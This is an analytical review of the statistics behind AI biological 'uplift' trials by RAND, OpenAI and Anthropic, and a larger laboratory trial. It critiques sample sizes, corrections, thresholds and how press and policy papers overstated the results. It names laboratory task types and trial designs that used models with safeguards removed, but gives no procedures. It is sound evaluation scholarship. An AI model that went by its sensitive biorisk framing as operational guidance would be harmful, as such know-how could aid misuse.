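Some of the overstatement is in the report itself. Its key findings include the lack of a significant difference and the much stronger claim that planning such an attack lay beyond the models' "capability frontier". However, at the end of their conclusions, Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

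RAND's online abstract was fairly careful. It said the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, although the study had measured only plans. The press release was headlined "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". RAND's newsletter item *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) went furthest, telling subscribers that existing models were "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". A nonsignificant result doesn't show that there is no effect, much less that the models are incapable of helping.

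The news site DailyAI covered the study under the subheading "We're OK for now." It told readers that ChatGPT wouldn't tell them anything they couldn't already Google, although it had noted one paragraph earlier that RAND hadn't named the models. It also quoted Mouton's warning that future models might close the gap.

The result also entered policy debates within weeks. *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress created, stated that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of someone creating a bioweapon, and one of the two references for that sentence was the RAND report. In April, the think tank ITIF argued in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats* (2024) that experts had changed their minds and that lawmakers should learn from this not to regulate early. Its evidence was the RAND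 study, OpenAI's trial and the commission paper. Because the commission paper relied on RAND, ITIF counted the same twelve plans twice. Policy papers on the other side had similarly counted the MIT classroom exercise several times.

Peppin and colleagues similarly wrote that the commission's conclusion "echoed" the evidence, without mentioning that the commission had cited part of that evidence. They also wrote that all the studies with an internet-only comparison found a nonsignificant increase in risk, but RAND's estimate was a decrease.

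### Walsh's critique and RAND's own limits

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) argued that readers should treat the RAND and OpenAI studies as opportunities to shape better research, not as definitive findings. Walsh thought RAND's press release might have overstated its conclusion because the study tested only planning. Since RAND didn't name the models, nobody could check whether the result held for a different model, or even for the same one. Reducing each plan to a number also hid why it failed, and knowing the reason would have helped in deciding what to guard against.

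Walsh also pointed out that with many more participants, the same differences in score could have been statistically significant. This is correct but not very relevant to RAND's study, because plans made with models scored lower overall. A larger study with the same gap would have shown that models make plans worse. The main problem with the small sample is that the true effect could be quite different from the one observed.

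Walsh thought RAND's design was better than OpenAI's in one respect. OpenAI tested a single scenario, while RAND used four and let its teams choose how to reach their goals, which makes the results easier to generalize. The drawback is that this freedom adds to the variation between plans.

Mouton and colleagues listed many limitations of their study. The participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers, and they could use only English-language sources and no printed material. The study also did not measure how far the models were from being useful, so the next version might have been useful.

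The study also didn't include models without safeguards. In the chat logs, model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. Model B refused less often, but some of its users spent time checking its answers. The experiment therefore tested the models' refusals and knowledge together, and it can't settle the MIT hackathon's question of what happens when anyone can remove the safeguards.

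The better case for reassurance rests on the plans' scores and the chat logs rather than on the significance test. No plan scored 7, the minimum the graders called satisfactory, and even at the top of the confidence interval the average plan with a model would score only 4.3. Mouton and colleagues also read all the chat logs and found nothing that gave teams a meaningful advantage over the internet. This is decent evidence that the public models of 2023, with their safeguards on, would not have made a typical team of this kind competent. But the danger comes more from unusually able groups than from typical ones, and even though none of the eleven teams with a model produced a satisfactory plan, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 24%.

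Any conclusions the study supports about AI apply to models from the summer of 2023, which much stronger ones have long since replaced. In another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded from a set of examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They claim only that this is possible with newer models, which can be true even if RAND's 2024 result was right about the older ones.

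## OpenAI's 2024 trial with 100 participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published in the same month as RAND's smaller study, describes a trial in which 100 people worked alone on biology tasks, half of them with the language model GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Critics objected that an unnecessary statistical correction had hidden a real effect. "At most" is also hard to defend, because the trial was too small to rule out a sizable benefit.

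### Two cohorts and five tasks

Fifty of the participants were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience. The other 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well, which made four groups of about 25 people. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version.

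The experts and students used different versions of the model, so nobody can tell why the experts gained more. They may have known better what to ask, or their version may have been more helpful. The students spent a fair amount of time struggling with the standard version's safeguards. Their median age was 25 and they were better educated than OpenAI had expected, so they may not represent typical undergraduates.

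Gryphon Scientific, the consulting firm that had supplied some of RAND's participants, wrote five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Participants completed all five in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Each task concerned a different agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a working plan. The trial therefore covered more than the single scenario that Walsh described.

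A Gryphon expert used detailed marking schemes to grade each answer from 1 to 10 on accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. Because the second expert confirmed existing scores instead of grading independently, this procedure doesn't measure inter-rater reliability. Participants rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10, and OpenAI recorded how long they took.

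The graders did not know which answers came from people with access to GPT-4, but they might sometimes have guessed, since those answers tended to be longer and more detailed. OpenAI acknowledged that the extra detail could also explain the gain in completeness. Language models write out a lot of detail, while people searching the web don't always write down everything they find.

### The gains and their margins of error

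OpenAI reported the average gains without confidence intervals or exact p-values. According to a footnote, the difference in accuracy would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only outcome tested, which allows a rough estimate of the uncertainty. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. With 25 people per arm, a difference is significant on such a test if it is at least 1.68 standard errors above zero. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88, the standard error was at most 0.88 / 1.68, or about 0.52 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends at most 1.05 points on either side of the estimate.

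The other intervals in the table are only approximate, because they assume that the remaining scores varied about as much as the experts' accuracy scores.

| Outcome | Average gain with GPT-4 (points) | Rough 95% interval, at its widest |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' accuracy | 0.88 | −0.2 to 1.9 |
| Students' accuracy | 0.25 | −0.8 to 1.3 |
| Experts' completeness | 0.82 | −0.2 to 1.9 |
| Students' completeness | 0.41 | −0.6 to 1.5 |

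Innovation scores were low in every cell, and GPT-4 neither saved time nor made the tasks feel easier.

With 25 people per arm, the usual formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 2.8 × √(2/25), or about 0.8 standard deviations. With an effect that large, the average GPT-4 user would outscore almost four in five controls. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. It limited the number of participants partly because of cost and partly because each additional one would learn something about creating biological threats.

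### How the correction changed the verdict

OpenAI ran a separate test for each outcome, task and cohort. Five outcomes, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests.

Even if GPT-4 had no effect, each test would have a 5% chance of a false positive. Fifty tests would produce an average of 2.5 false positives. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

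The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, the threshold is 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, so a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false positives across the 50 tests at or below 5%.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces statistical power. With 25 people per arm, a single one-sided test at the usual cut-off would detect a true effect of half a standard deviation about 54% of the time. At a cut-off of 0.001, this falls to about 8%, and the minimum detectable effect rises from about 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations. The correction is also stricter than necessary when tests are correlated, as *Distal outcomes in mixture modeling* notes. OpenAI's tests were probably correlated, because the same people did all five tasks and the same answers received several scores.

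None of the 50 differences passed the corrected cut-off.

### One hypothesis or fifty

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued in his newsletter that OpenAI should not have applied the Bonferroni correction. The correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one looks interesting. This trial had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that a language model makes people more accurate. Marcus wanted a single test of total accuracy, which, according to OpenAI's own footnote, would have been statistically significant.

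Marcus also pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached a high accuracy score with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to the 1 in 32 chance of five coins all landing heads. But the five results aren't independent like coin flips, because they all come from the same 50 experts.

The best argument for correcting for multiple comparisons is based on OpenAI's aim of developing a "tripwire", a test that would signal when a model needed more caution. If a significant result on any one of 50 tests could set it off, without a correction it would go off most of the time even for a useless model. Accuracy was also the outcome on which experts gained most. If only the innovation score had risen, a critic could have said that the obvious hypothesis was about new ideas.

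Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, propose that researchers should correct for multiple testing if, and only if, they give some results more emphasis because their p-values are small. By this rule, anyone who singled out total accuracy after seeing that it was significant should correct for the alternatives, unless they would have led with accuracy whatever the result.

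Marcus's argument is stronger than OpenAI's, though by less than he suggested. Accuracy was a natural main outcome, since OpenAI listed it first and set a level of concern for it. Correcting for all 50 tests protected against false claims about individual tasks, which were of little interest. Some correction was still needed because there were two cohorts. A sensible plan would have named total accuracy as the main outcome in advance and tested it once in each cohort, with a significance cut-off of 0.025.

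| Rule | Cut-off for p | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Test every outcome, task and cohort, with Bonferroni | 0.001 | Nothing significant |
| Test total accuracy in each cohort, with Bonferroni | 0.025 | Experts' gain significant only if its p-value was below 0.025 |
| Test experts' total accuracy only | 0.05 | Significant, if OpenAI's footnote refers to the experts |
| Count the tasks on which more experts scored highly with GPT-4 | 0.05 | p = 0.03, but only by treating the tasks as independent |

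Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that their rule does not help when researchers hope to find no effect, as they often do when a company checks a new drug for side effects. An AI developer testing its own model has a similar interest, and a stricter cut-off makes it easier to report no effect. OpenAI raised a version of this problem, writing that standard methods mainly guard against false positives, while missing a real danger may be far worse.

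### How much improvement would matter

Statistical significance doesn't show whether an effect is large enough to matter. With thousands of participants, a gain of 0.1 points could be significant and still make no practical difference.

Medicine has ways of deciding what counts as a meaningful change. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of patients with back pain who mark their pain on a 100-millimeter line. Patients report feeling slightly better, instead of the same, once their mark changes by 9 millimeters, so researchers can treat smaller changes as unimportant. There is no comparable way to determine how many points on OpenAI's scale would turn a failed attack into a successful one.

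OpenAI chose an accuracy score of 8 as its threshold for increased concern. In principle only a 10 meant that someone had completed the task, but OpenAI reasoned that scores close to 10 were also worrying. It also tried thresholds of 9 and 10, which revealed little because very few people scored that high on four of the five tasks, and 7, which gave much the same result as 8. These are reasonable grounds for choosing a workable cut-off, but they don't connect a score of 8 to any real-world danger. OpenAI conceded that it didn't know how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous.

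On every task, more experts scored at least 8 with GPT-4 than without it. No difference was statistically significant, either on single tasks or in the total number of high scores, though OpenAI described the effects on the total as "moderately large".

Marcus highlighted one task in which four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with one of the 25 without it, and wrote that experts might be four times more likely to succeed with the model. The risk ratio is 4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 33, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.35. Marcus also picked this task out of ten comparisons (five tasks in two cohorts) because it stood out, and corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to guard against this kind of selection. OpenAI would have needed about 95 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 4% to 16%.

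Converting scores to pass or fail also discards information. An improvement from 3 to 7 counts as no change, while an improvement from 7 to 8 counts as a success.

### When an early mistake cancels later steps

The accuracy score also discarded information because participants who missed a preliminary step got no points for more advanced steps in the same part of the task. OpenAI reasoned that failing a basic step would prevent success at everything after it. Walsh objected that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who got nothing right. The two would pose very different threats, since the first has only one mistake to fix.

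Stopping the score at the first mistake can make an effect harder to detect. Suppose a task has five steps worth a point each, and AI raises a person's chance of getting each step right from 80% to 90%. If every correct step counts, the average score rises from 4.0 to 4.5. If scoring stops at the first mistake, it rises from about 2.7 to 3.7. The gain in points doubles, but the scores also vary much more, because one mistake can now lose a person up to five points. The effect therefore shrinks from 0.63 to 0.53 standard deviations, and a trial would need over 40% more people to detect it.

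The scoring rule can also distort the trial's results. If users kept missing a basic step, a model that helped only with advanced steps would not raise their scores. A model that fixed the basic mistake would raise them a lot, because users would also get credit for later steps they already knew. A gain of 0.88 points is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where in the tasks it came from. Also reporting a score that gave credit for every correct step would have helped.

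### "At most a mild uplift"

OpenAI's best estimate for experts, a gain of 0.88 points, could fairly be called mild. But "at most" refers to the upper limit, and the 95% interval extends as high as 1.9 points. A gain that large would take someone with a score just above 6 past OpenAI's threshold of concern.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing for claims of this kind. Researchers state the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. To pass, the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely inside the range of effects considered too small to matter. The interval for the experts' accuracy could reach almost 1.8 points. OpenAI would have had to defend a gain of that size as mild, and it never stated an upper limit for a mild gain. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift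 Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) did judge the results of a 527-team trial against a stated threshold.

OpenAI's full report was more cautious than its headline. It said the research version of GPT-4 may increase experts' access to information about biological threats, and called for more work. Much of the coverage was more reassuring than the report. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* told readers, with some sarcasm, that they were probably fine. A newsletter item headed *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* reported that the model was "no more risky than online search", although participants using the model had scored higher on average. In September 2026 the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still listed the trial among controlled studies that had found limited evidence of a substantial increase in capability. That is accurate, but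 the trial was too small to provide much evidence either way.

In its next trial, OpenAI fixed one flaw by randomly assigning both experts and novices to the internet, the standard model or a research version without refusals. This made it possible to separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of expertise. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which documents the safety testing of a later model, presents the pass rates in a chart without discussing statistical power, and rates the biological risk as low.

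Developers still draw strong conclusions from small trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial of whether a new model, Beam, helped novices more than another model, Kimi K3. The result was not significant. The report acknowledges a small sample and an outlier, yet concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". Both models could help novices a great deal without differing significantly from each other.

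## Anthropic's planning trials and the decision to add safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had. Part of the reason was a trial with eight to ten people per group, in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The average score of people using the model was about two and a half times that of people with only the internet. Anthropic had decided that the risk would be acceptable if this ratio was no higher than 2.8, but the trial was far too small to show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8.

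### Two days to write a plan

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which documents the safety testing of Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, covers the trial in about a page. Participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan. The control group could use basic internet resources. The others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed, so refusals didn't hinder them as they had RAND's teams. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

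| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

All the participants made critical errors. Besides the limit of 2.8, Anthropic had set a ratio of 5 as the point where a model would create significant additional risk. It acknowledged that writing a plan is a much weaker test than carrying one out, but said it had used a similar threshold to be conservative.

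Anthropic called the trial controlled but didn't report whether it assigned people to groups at random, whether the graders knew which plans had AI help, or how closely the graders agreed with each other.

### What "± 13%" could mean

Anthropic didn't define the "±" either. It could be a standard error, half the width of a 95% confidence interval, or the standard deviation of individual scores, and these imply very different amounts of uncertainty.

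A standard error of 13 points is unlikely. With eight to ten people per group, it would mean that individual scores had a standard deviation of 37 to 41 points, which is close to the largest possible if scores run from 0 to 100 and average 25. Nearly everyone would have to score close to 0 or close to 100. That is hard to believe, because the rubric measured how close each plan came to a working solution and everyone made critical errors.

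To get an interval for the ratio, start by dividing each group's margin by its average. If 13 points is half the width of a 95% interval, that gives 13/25 = 0.52 for the controls and 13/63 = 0.21 for the Opus 4 group. The two combine as

√(0.52² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.56.

This margin is on a logarithmic scale, so the interval runs from 2.53 / e^0.56 to 2.53 × e^0.56, or about 1.4 to 4.4.

| Meaning of "± 13%" | Standard deviation of individual scores (points) | Approximate 95% interval for the ratio |
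|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 37 to 41 | 0.8 to 7.6 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 19 to 21 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard deviation, with nine people per group | 13 | 1.8 to 3.6 |

All three intervals contain 2.8.

The control group accounts for 86% of the squared uncertainty in the ratio calculated above. Both averages have a margin of 13 points, but that is half of the controls' average and only a fifth of the Opus 4 group's. If each group had nine people, one control scoring about 22 points lower would have reduced the control average to 22.5% and raised the ratio to 2.8. One member of the Opus 4 group would have had to score 63 points higher to have the same effect, and the average member had only 37 points left to gain.

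The logarithmic approximation understates the uncertainty. Fieller's method, a standard way to handle a ratio whose denominator is imprecisely estimated, raises the upper end of the 1.4 to 4.4 interval to about 5.4, which also exceeds Anthropic's higher threshold. If 13 points were a standard error, the interval would have no upper limit, because the controls' true average could be close to zero.

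The difference between the averages is estimated much more precisely, at 38 points, give or take about 18 if "±" is a 95% half-width. So, unlike RAND's and OpenAI's trials, this one found a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. This is decent evidence that Opus 4 helped people write higher-scoring plans, provided the groups were comparable and the grading was fair.

Showing that the ratio was below 2.8 would have required many more participants. If the true ratio were 2.53, a trial would need roughly 190 to 440 people per arm to have an 80% chance of showing this, depending on whether "±" is a standard deviation or a 95% half-width.

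### Why Anthropic added the safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments, bases a model's required safeguards on what the model can do. A model crosses one of the policy's capability thresholds if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons capable of mass harm. Such a model needs the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous conversations about biology and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

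The estimate of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3" and added the safeguards as a provisional precaution. It said it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible way to read such a noisy number, because when the rule is to add safeguards unless a company can exclude the danger, the upper end of the interval matters more than the best estimate.

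Anthropic also had evidence from outside the trial. Deloitte specialists who questioned Opus 4 over three days reported substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process. The model scored 0.83 on one of two automated virology tests, above the 0.80 that Anthropic took as a sign of dangerous capability, and 0.72 on the other. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. A separate internal team reviewed the evidence before the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the decision.

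Anthropic was less careful with Sonnet 4, which it released under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. It took the ratio of 1.70 as a sign that the model fell short of the threshold. But if "±" is a 95% half-width, the interval for that ratio runs from about 0.95 to 3.0, so it also contains the threshold of 2.8. If "±" is a standard deviation, the interval ends at about 2.5 and the conclusion holds. Anthropic also noted that participants had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the one it released.

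The other tests gave better support for treating the two models differently. Deloitte's specialists rated Sonnet 4 about the same as the previous Sonnet and clearly below Opus 4. The trial also gives better evidence about the gap between the models than about either model's ratio to the control group, because the gap doesn't depend on the poorly measured control average. Opus 4 users scored 21 points higher than Sonnet 4 users, with a margin of error of about 17 points if "±" is the half-width of a 95% confidence interval.

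### What reporters and critics made of it

Perrigo reported the decision on the day of the release in a TIME exclusive, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The article opened with a warning, attributed to Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, that the newest models might help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic. Further down, Kaplan said that the company wasn't claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was close enough that Anthropic couldn't rule it out. The article also reported that people with Opus 4 had performed at a "significantly greater" level than people with Google search or earlier models, but it didn't mention that each group had at most ten people or that the participants had only written plans.

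Three weeks later, the research organization Epoch AI published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a critique of such tests at eight AI companies. Ho and Berg objected that Anthropic hadn't explained how it chose the thresholds of 2.8 and 5 and hadn't published the rubric. They also found the higher threshold puzzling. With controls at 25%, a ratio of 5 requires an average score of 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%.

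Anthropic had offered an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, also without defining it. Ho and Berg guessed that this meant the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the AI group's average. If so, the two thresholds are equivalent, since 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

Some secrecy makes sense, because a detailed rubric for weapons plans could help someone write such a plan. Ho and Berg accepted this but doubted that it explained everything Anthropic had left out. Neither the range of possible scores nor the meaning of "±" would help an attacker. They added that companies testing their own models have an incentive to find less danger, so outside testers would be more credible. In this case, though, the result led Anthropic to accept the extra costs of adding safeguards.

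They also objected that a written plan leaves out much of what stops people in practice, such as a lack of hands-on skill or access to a laboratory. They concluded that the companies' tests were not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding the safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible and nobody had stronger evidence against it.

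In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

Anthropic set out its defense in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025). The company called written trials imperfect proxies and described AI biorisk as a low-probability, high-impact scenario, but argued that the results made it plausible that AI could help a malicious non-expert more than the internet does. The trial can support a claim this modest.

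Two other arguments in the same essay rely more heavily on small samples. Anthropic presented its result as an important update to RAND's finding of no significant difference, arguing that models had improved a great deal since 2023. Models had improved, but RAND also tested teams instead of individuals, used models that refused questions and had different graders, so comparing the trials doesn't isolate the effect of better models. Anthropic also described a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people in which AI gave no detectable uplift and everyone did surprisingly well. It took this to hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many think. But the tasks were basic, and AI has little room to help if the controls do well on every task. Anthropic acknowledged that the pilot was small and simple, and was co-sponsoring a much larger laboratory trial.

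### Near misses and a moved threshold

In Anthropic's next trials, people with PhD-level training wrote a detailed virology protocol instead of a plan for acquiring a weapon. The company was already applying ASL-3 safeguards to its best models, and it wanted to know whether those models could help experts enough to need stricter ones.

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had pre-registered what would count as an important signal. The result would qualify if the group with Claude scored more than twice as high as the controls, or if its protocols averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. A critical failure is one that would probably ruin the procedure. The group with Claude scored 1.97 times as high as the controls, and its protocols averaged 5.8 critical failures.

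This result missed a ratio of 2 by even less than Opus 4's did. The group with Claude averaged 0.668, so the controls must have averaged about 0.339. If they had averaged 0.334, the ratio would have been 2. The trial had 11 controls, so the ratio would have reached 2 if one of them had scored about six points lower out of 100. No conclusion should rest on which side of 2 the result fell.

The deadline also affected the ratio. Participants had four days in this trial and two in the corresponding Opus 4 trial, and Anthropic noted that the controls scored higher with the extra time. The same model could therefore produce a lower ratio just because everyone had longer to work.

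Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and this time people had three days. Anthropic reported that those using the new model scored 0.52, compared with 0.61 for Opus 4.5 and 0.50 for the older Opus 4. The deadlines and chance in recruiting ten people are more likely explanations for the low score than a loss of nine months of progress in the models' biology skills. The Opus 4.5 score had also changed without explanation, from 0.668 in that model's own system card to 0.61.

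In a separate trial of creative biology, 20 people with PhDs worked for up to 20 hours, and those with access to Claude scored about twice as high as the controls. Anthropic had required a significant difference and some complete successes. Graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

Anthropic also changed the threshold for the virology trial. After further analysis and talks with experts, it lowered the average number of critical failures that would count as a warning from 4.5 to 1.8. This made no difference for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6. Users of the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3 in the results that Anthropic published in April 2026. That would have been an important signal under the old threshold but was not notable under the new one.

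The stricter threshold is defensible because a protocol with four fatal errors doesn't work. Anthropic also made the change before it published the Mythos Preview result, and had warned at the time of Opus 4.5 that it might revise the threshold. But neither threshold is based on published evidence about how often people with such protocols succeed, and with groups this small, the choice of threshold can matter as much as the data.

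| Model | Task | People with Claude / controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Acquisition plan | 8–10 per group | 63% against 25% |
| Opus 4.5 | Virology protocol | 10 / 11 | 1.97 times the control score, 5.8 critical failures |
| Opus 4.6 | Virology protocol | 10 / 6 | 0.52, 6.6 critical failures |
| Opus 4.6 | Creative biology | 20 in total | About twice the control score |
| Mythos Preview | Virology protocol | 12 / 6 | 0.64 against 0.37, 4.3 critical failures |
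| Mythos 5 | Chemistry scenario | 7 / 3 | "Significant uplift", no scores published |

Mythos Preview users scored significantly higher than the controls, averaging about 1.7 times as much. Anthropic assigned 12 people to the user group and 6 to the control group, but the control group should have been the larger one because the lower average contributes more uncertainty to the ratio. Splitting the same 18 people into 7 users and 11 controls would have reduced the standard error of the ratio (on the logarithmic scale) by about 15%, assuming that scores varied equally in both groups.

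By this time the ratio mattered less, because Anthropic's remaining threshold counted only the critical failures of people who had Claude. This avoids the ratio's unstable denominator, but an absolute score doesn't measure uplift, since a group of unusually good virologists could meet the threshold without any AI. In five runs on its own, the model averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the people it was helping.

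### Better reporting, smaller groups

The reporting improved for a while. The Opus 4.5 system card gave no group sizes. These first appeared in the Mythos Preview system card, which also gave the size of every other group, the 96 points on the rubric and the differences in deadlines. Deloitte had graded the 2025 plans, while several outside experts independently graded the newer creative biology and scenario trials. But Anthropic didn't publish any measure of how well those experts agreed.

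The three human exercises that Anthropic described for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 were all very small, with groups no larger than in earlier trials. In one, seven chemists with the model did better than three without it. With groups that small, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.9 standard deviations, and Anthropic reported neither the scores nor a statistical test. In another, five teams of three used the model to write scenarios for a biological attack and rated how much it helped them. Anthropic described no internet-only teams for comparison.

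In the most influential exercise, six pairs, each with a biologist and someone skilled at using language models, worked for 16 hours on a defensive problem in plant disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in the subject and three were not. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat every specialist pair, and Anthropic suggested that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It called this result the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be near the higher biological threshold, which concerns whether a model can stand in for scarce world-class experts.

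If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. All six pairs had the model, so it is unknown whether the specialists would have won without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. That would be an enormous saving, but the figure is an expert guess that was not tested with a control group.

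Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the higher threshold, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It still restricted advanced biology research in Claude Fable 5, the version for general use. As with Opus 4, Anthropic added safeguards because of weak but worrying evidence, without finding that the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

The importance of any one trial has changed since 2025. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on uplift trials and expert questioning, because models had outgrown most of its automated tests. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with keeping that model at ASL-3 but warned that the company's process "is breaking down". The same month, Anthropic adopted a new version of the policy that put less weight on whether a single test could rule a danger in or out and more on an overall judgment.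 Anthropic now assumes that its strongest models meet the lower threshold, the one at issue with Opus 4, unless there is compelling evidence that they don't. It ran no new trial with novices on that question for Mythos 5.

Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 the same way in September 2026. It now states outright on its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, that models at the level of Mythos Preview could be misused to create dangerous weapons.

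Small human studies still matter for the higher threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the model released that September, drew attention to Anthropic's dependence on human-intensive evaluations. In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

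## The 153-person laboratory trial of 2025 and other larger biology trials

Anthropic's trials, like RAND's and OpenAI's before them, mostly scored documents, but a novice with a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks to see whether AI helped them do the work. Four people with AI and five without it completed the main sequence of tasks. With so few successes, the trial could not precisely measure the ratio between the two groups' success rates, but it could rule out the large increase that most experts had predicted.

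### Eight weeks at the bench

Most of the participants were undergraduates in the Boston area, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They came in for 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which models the essential steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Each task used unrelated, harmless materials.

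The team told participants what to achieve but not how to do it. Participants had to choose their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and they could try as often as they liked.

The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, but with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to a group. Four people in the control group later admitted to using AI tools, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

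The scoring was much better than in the trials of written plans. Instruments counted living cells and read DNA sequences, so the result didn't depend on experts agreeing on a mark. Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both arms together, and the staff who measured them didn't know who had used AI. The participants did know, which is unavoidable when the treatment is a chatbot. The team had pre-registered the trial, with completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome.

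### Four successes and five

| Task | Success rate the team expected (internet / AI) | Actual rate, internet | Actual rate, AI | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 53% / 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% / 85.5% | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 42% / 63% | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
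| Measuring RNA | | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 18.8% / 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The bottom row is the main result. The success rate was about a fifth lower in the AI arm (a risk ratio of 0.79), but two more successes would have given that arm the higher rate. The interval runs from a three-quarters reduction in the chance of success with AI to more than two and a half times the chance without it.

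The trial measured the difference in percentage points much more precisely, at −1.4 points with an interval from −9.9 to +6.9. The team had planned for an increase of 21.6 points, and the data exclude an effect anywhere near that size. Although the trial was underpowered, it is strong evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it provides very little evidence on whether they doubled a small chance of success.

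Which of these matters depends on how many people would try. Seven extra successes per hundred attempts may not produce even one if only a handful of people would try, but the same increase would be alarming if thousands would.

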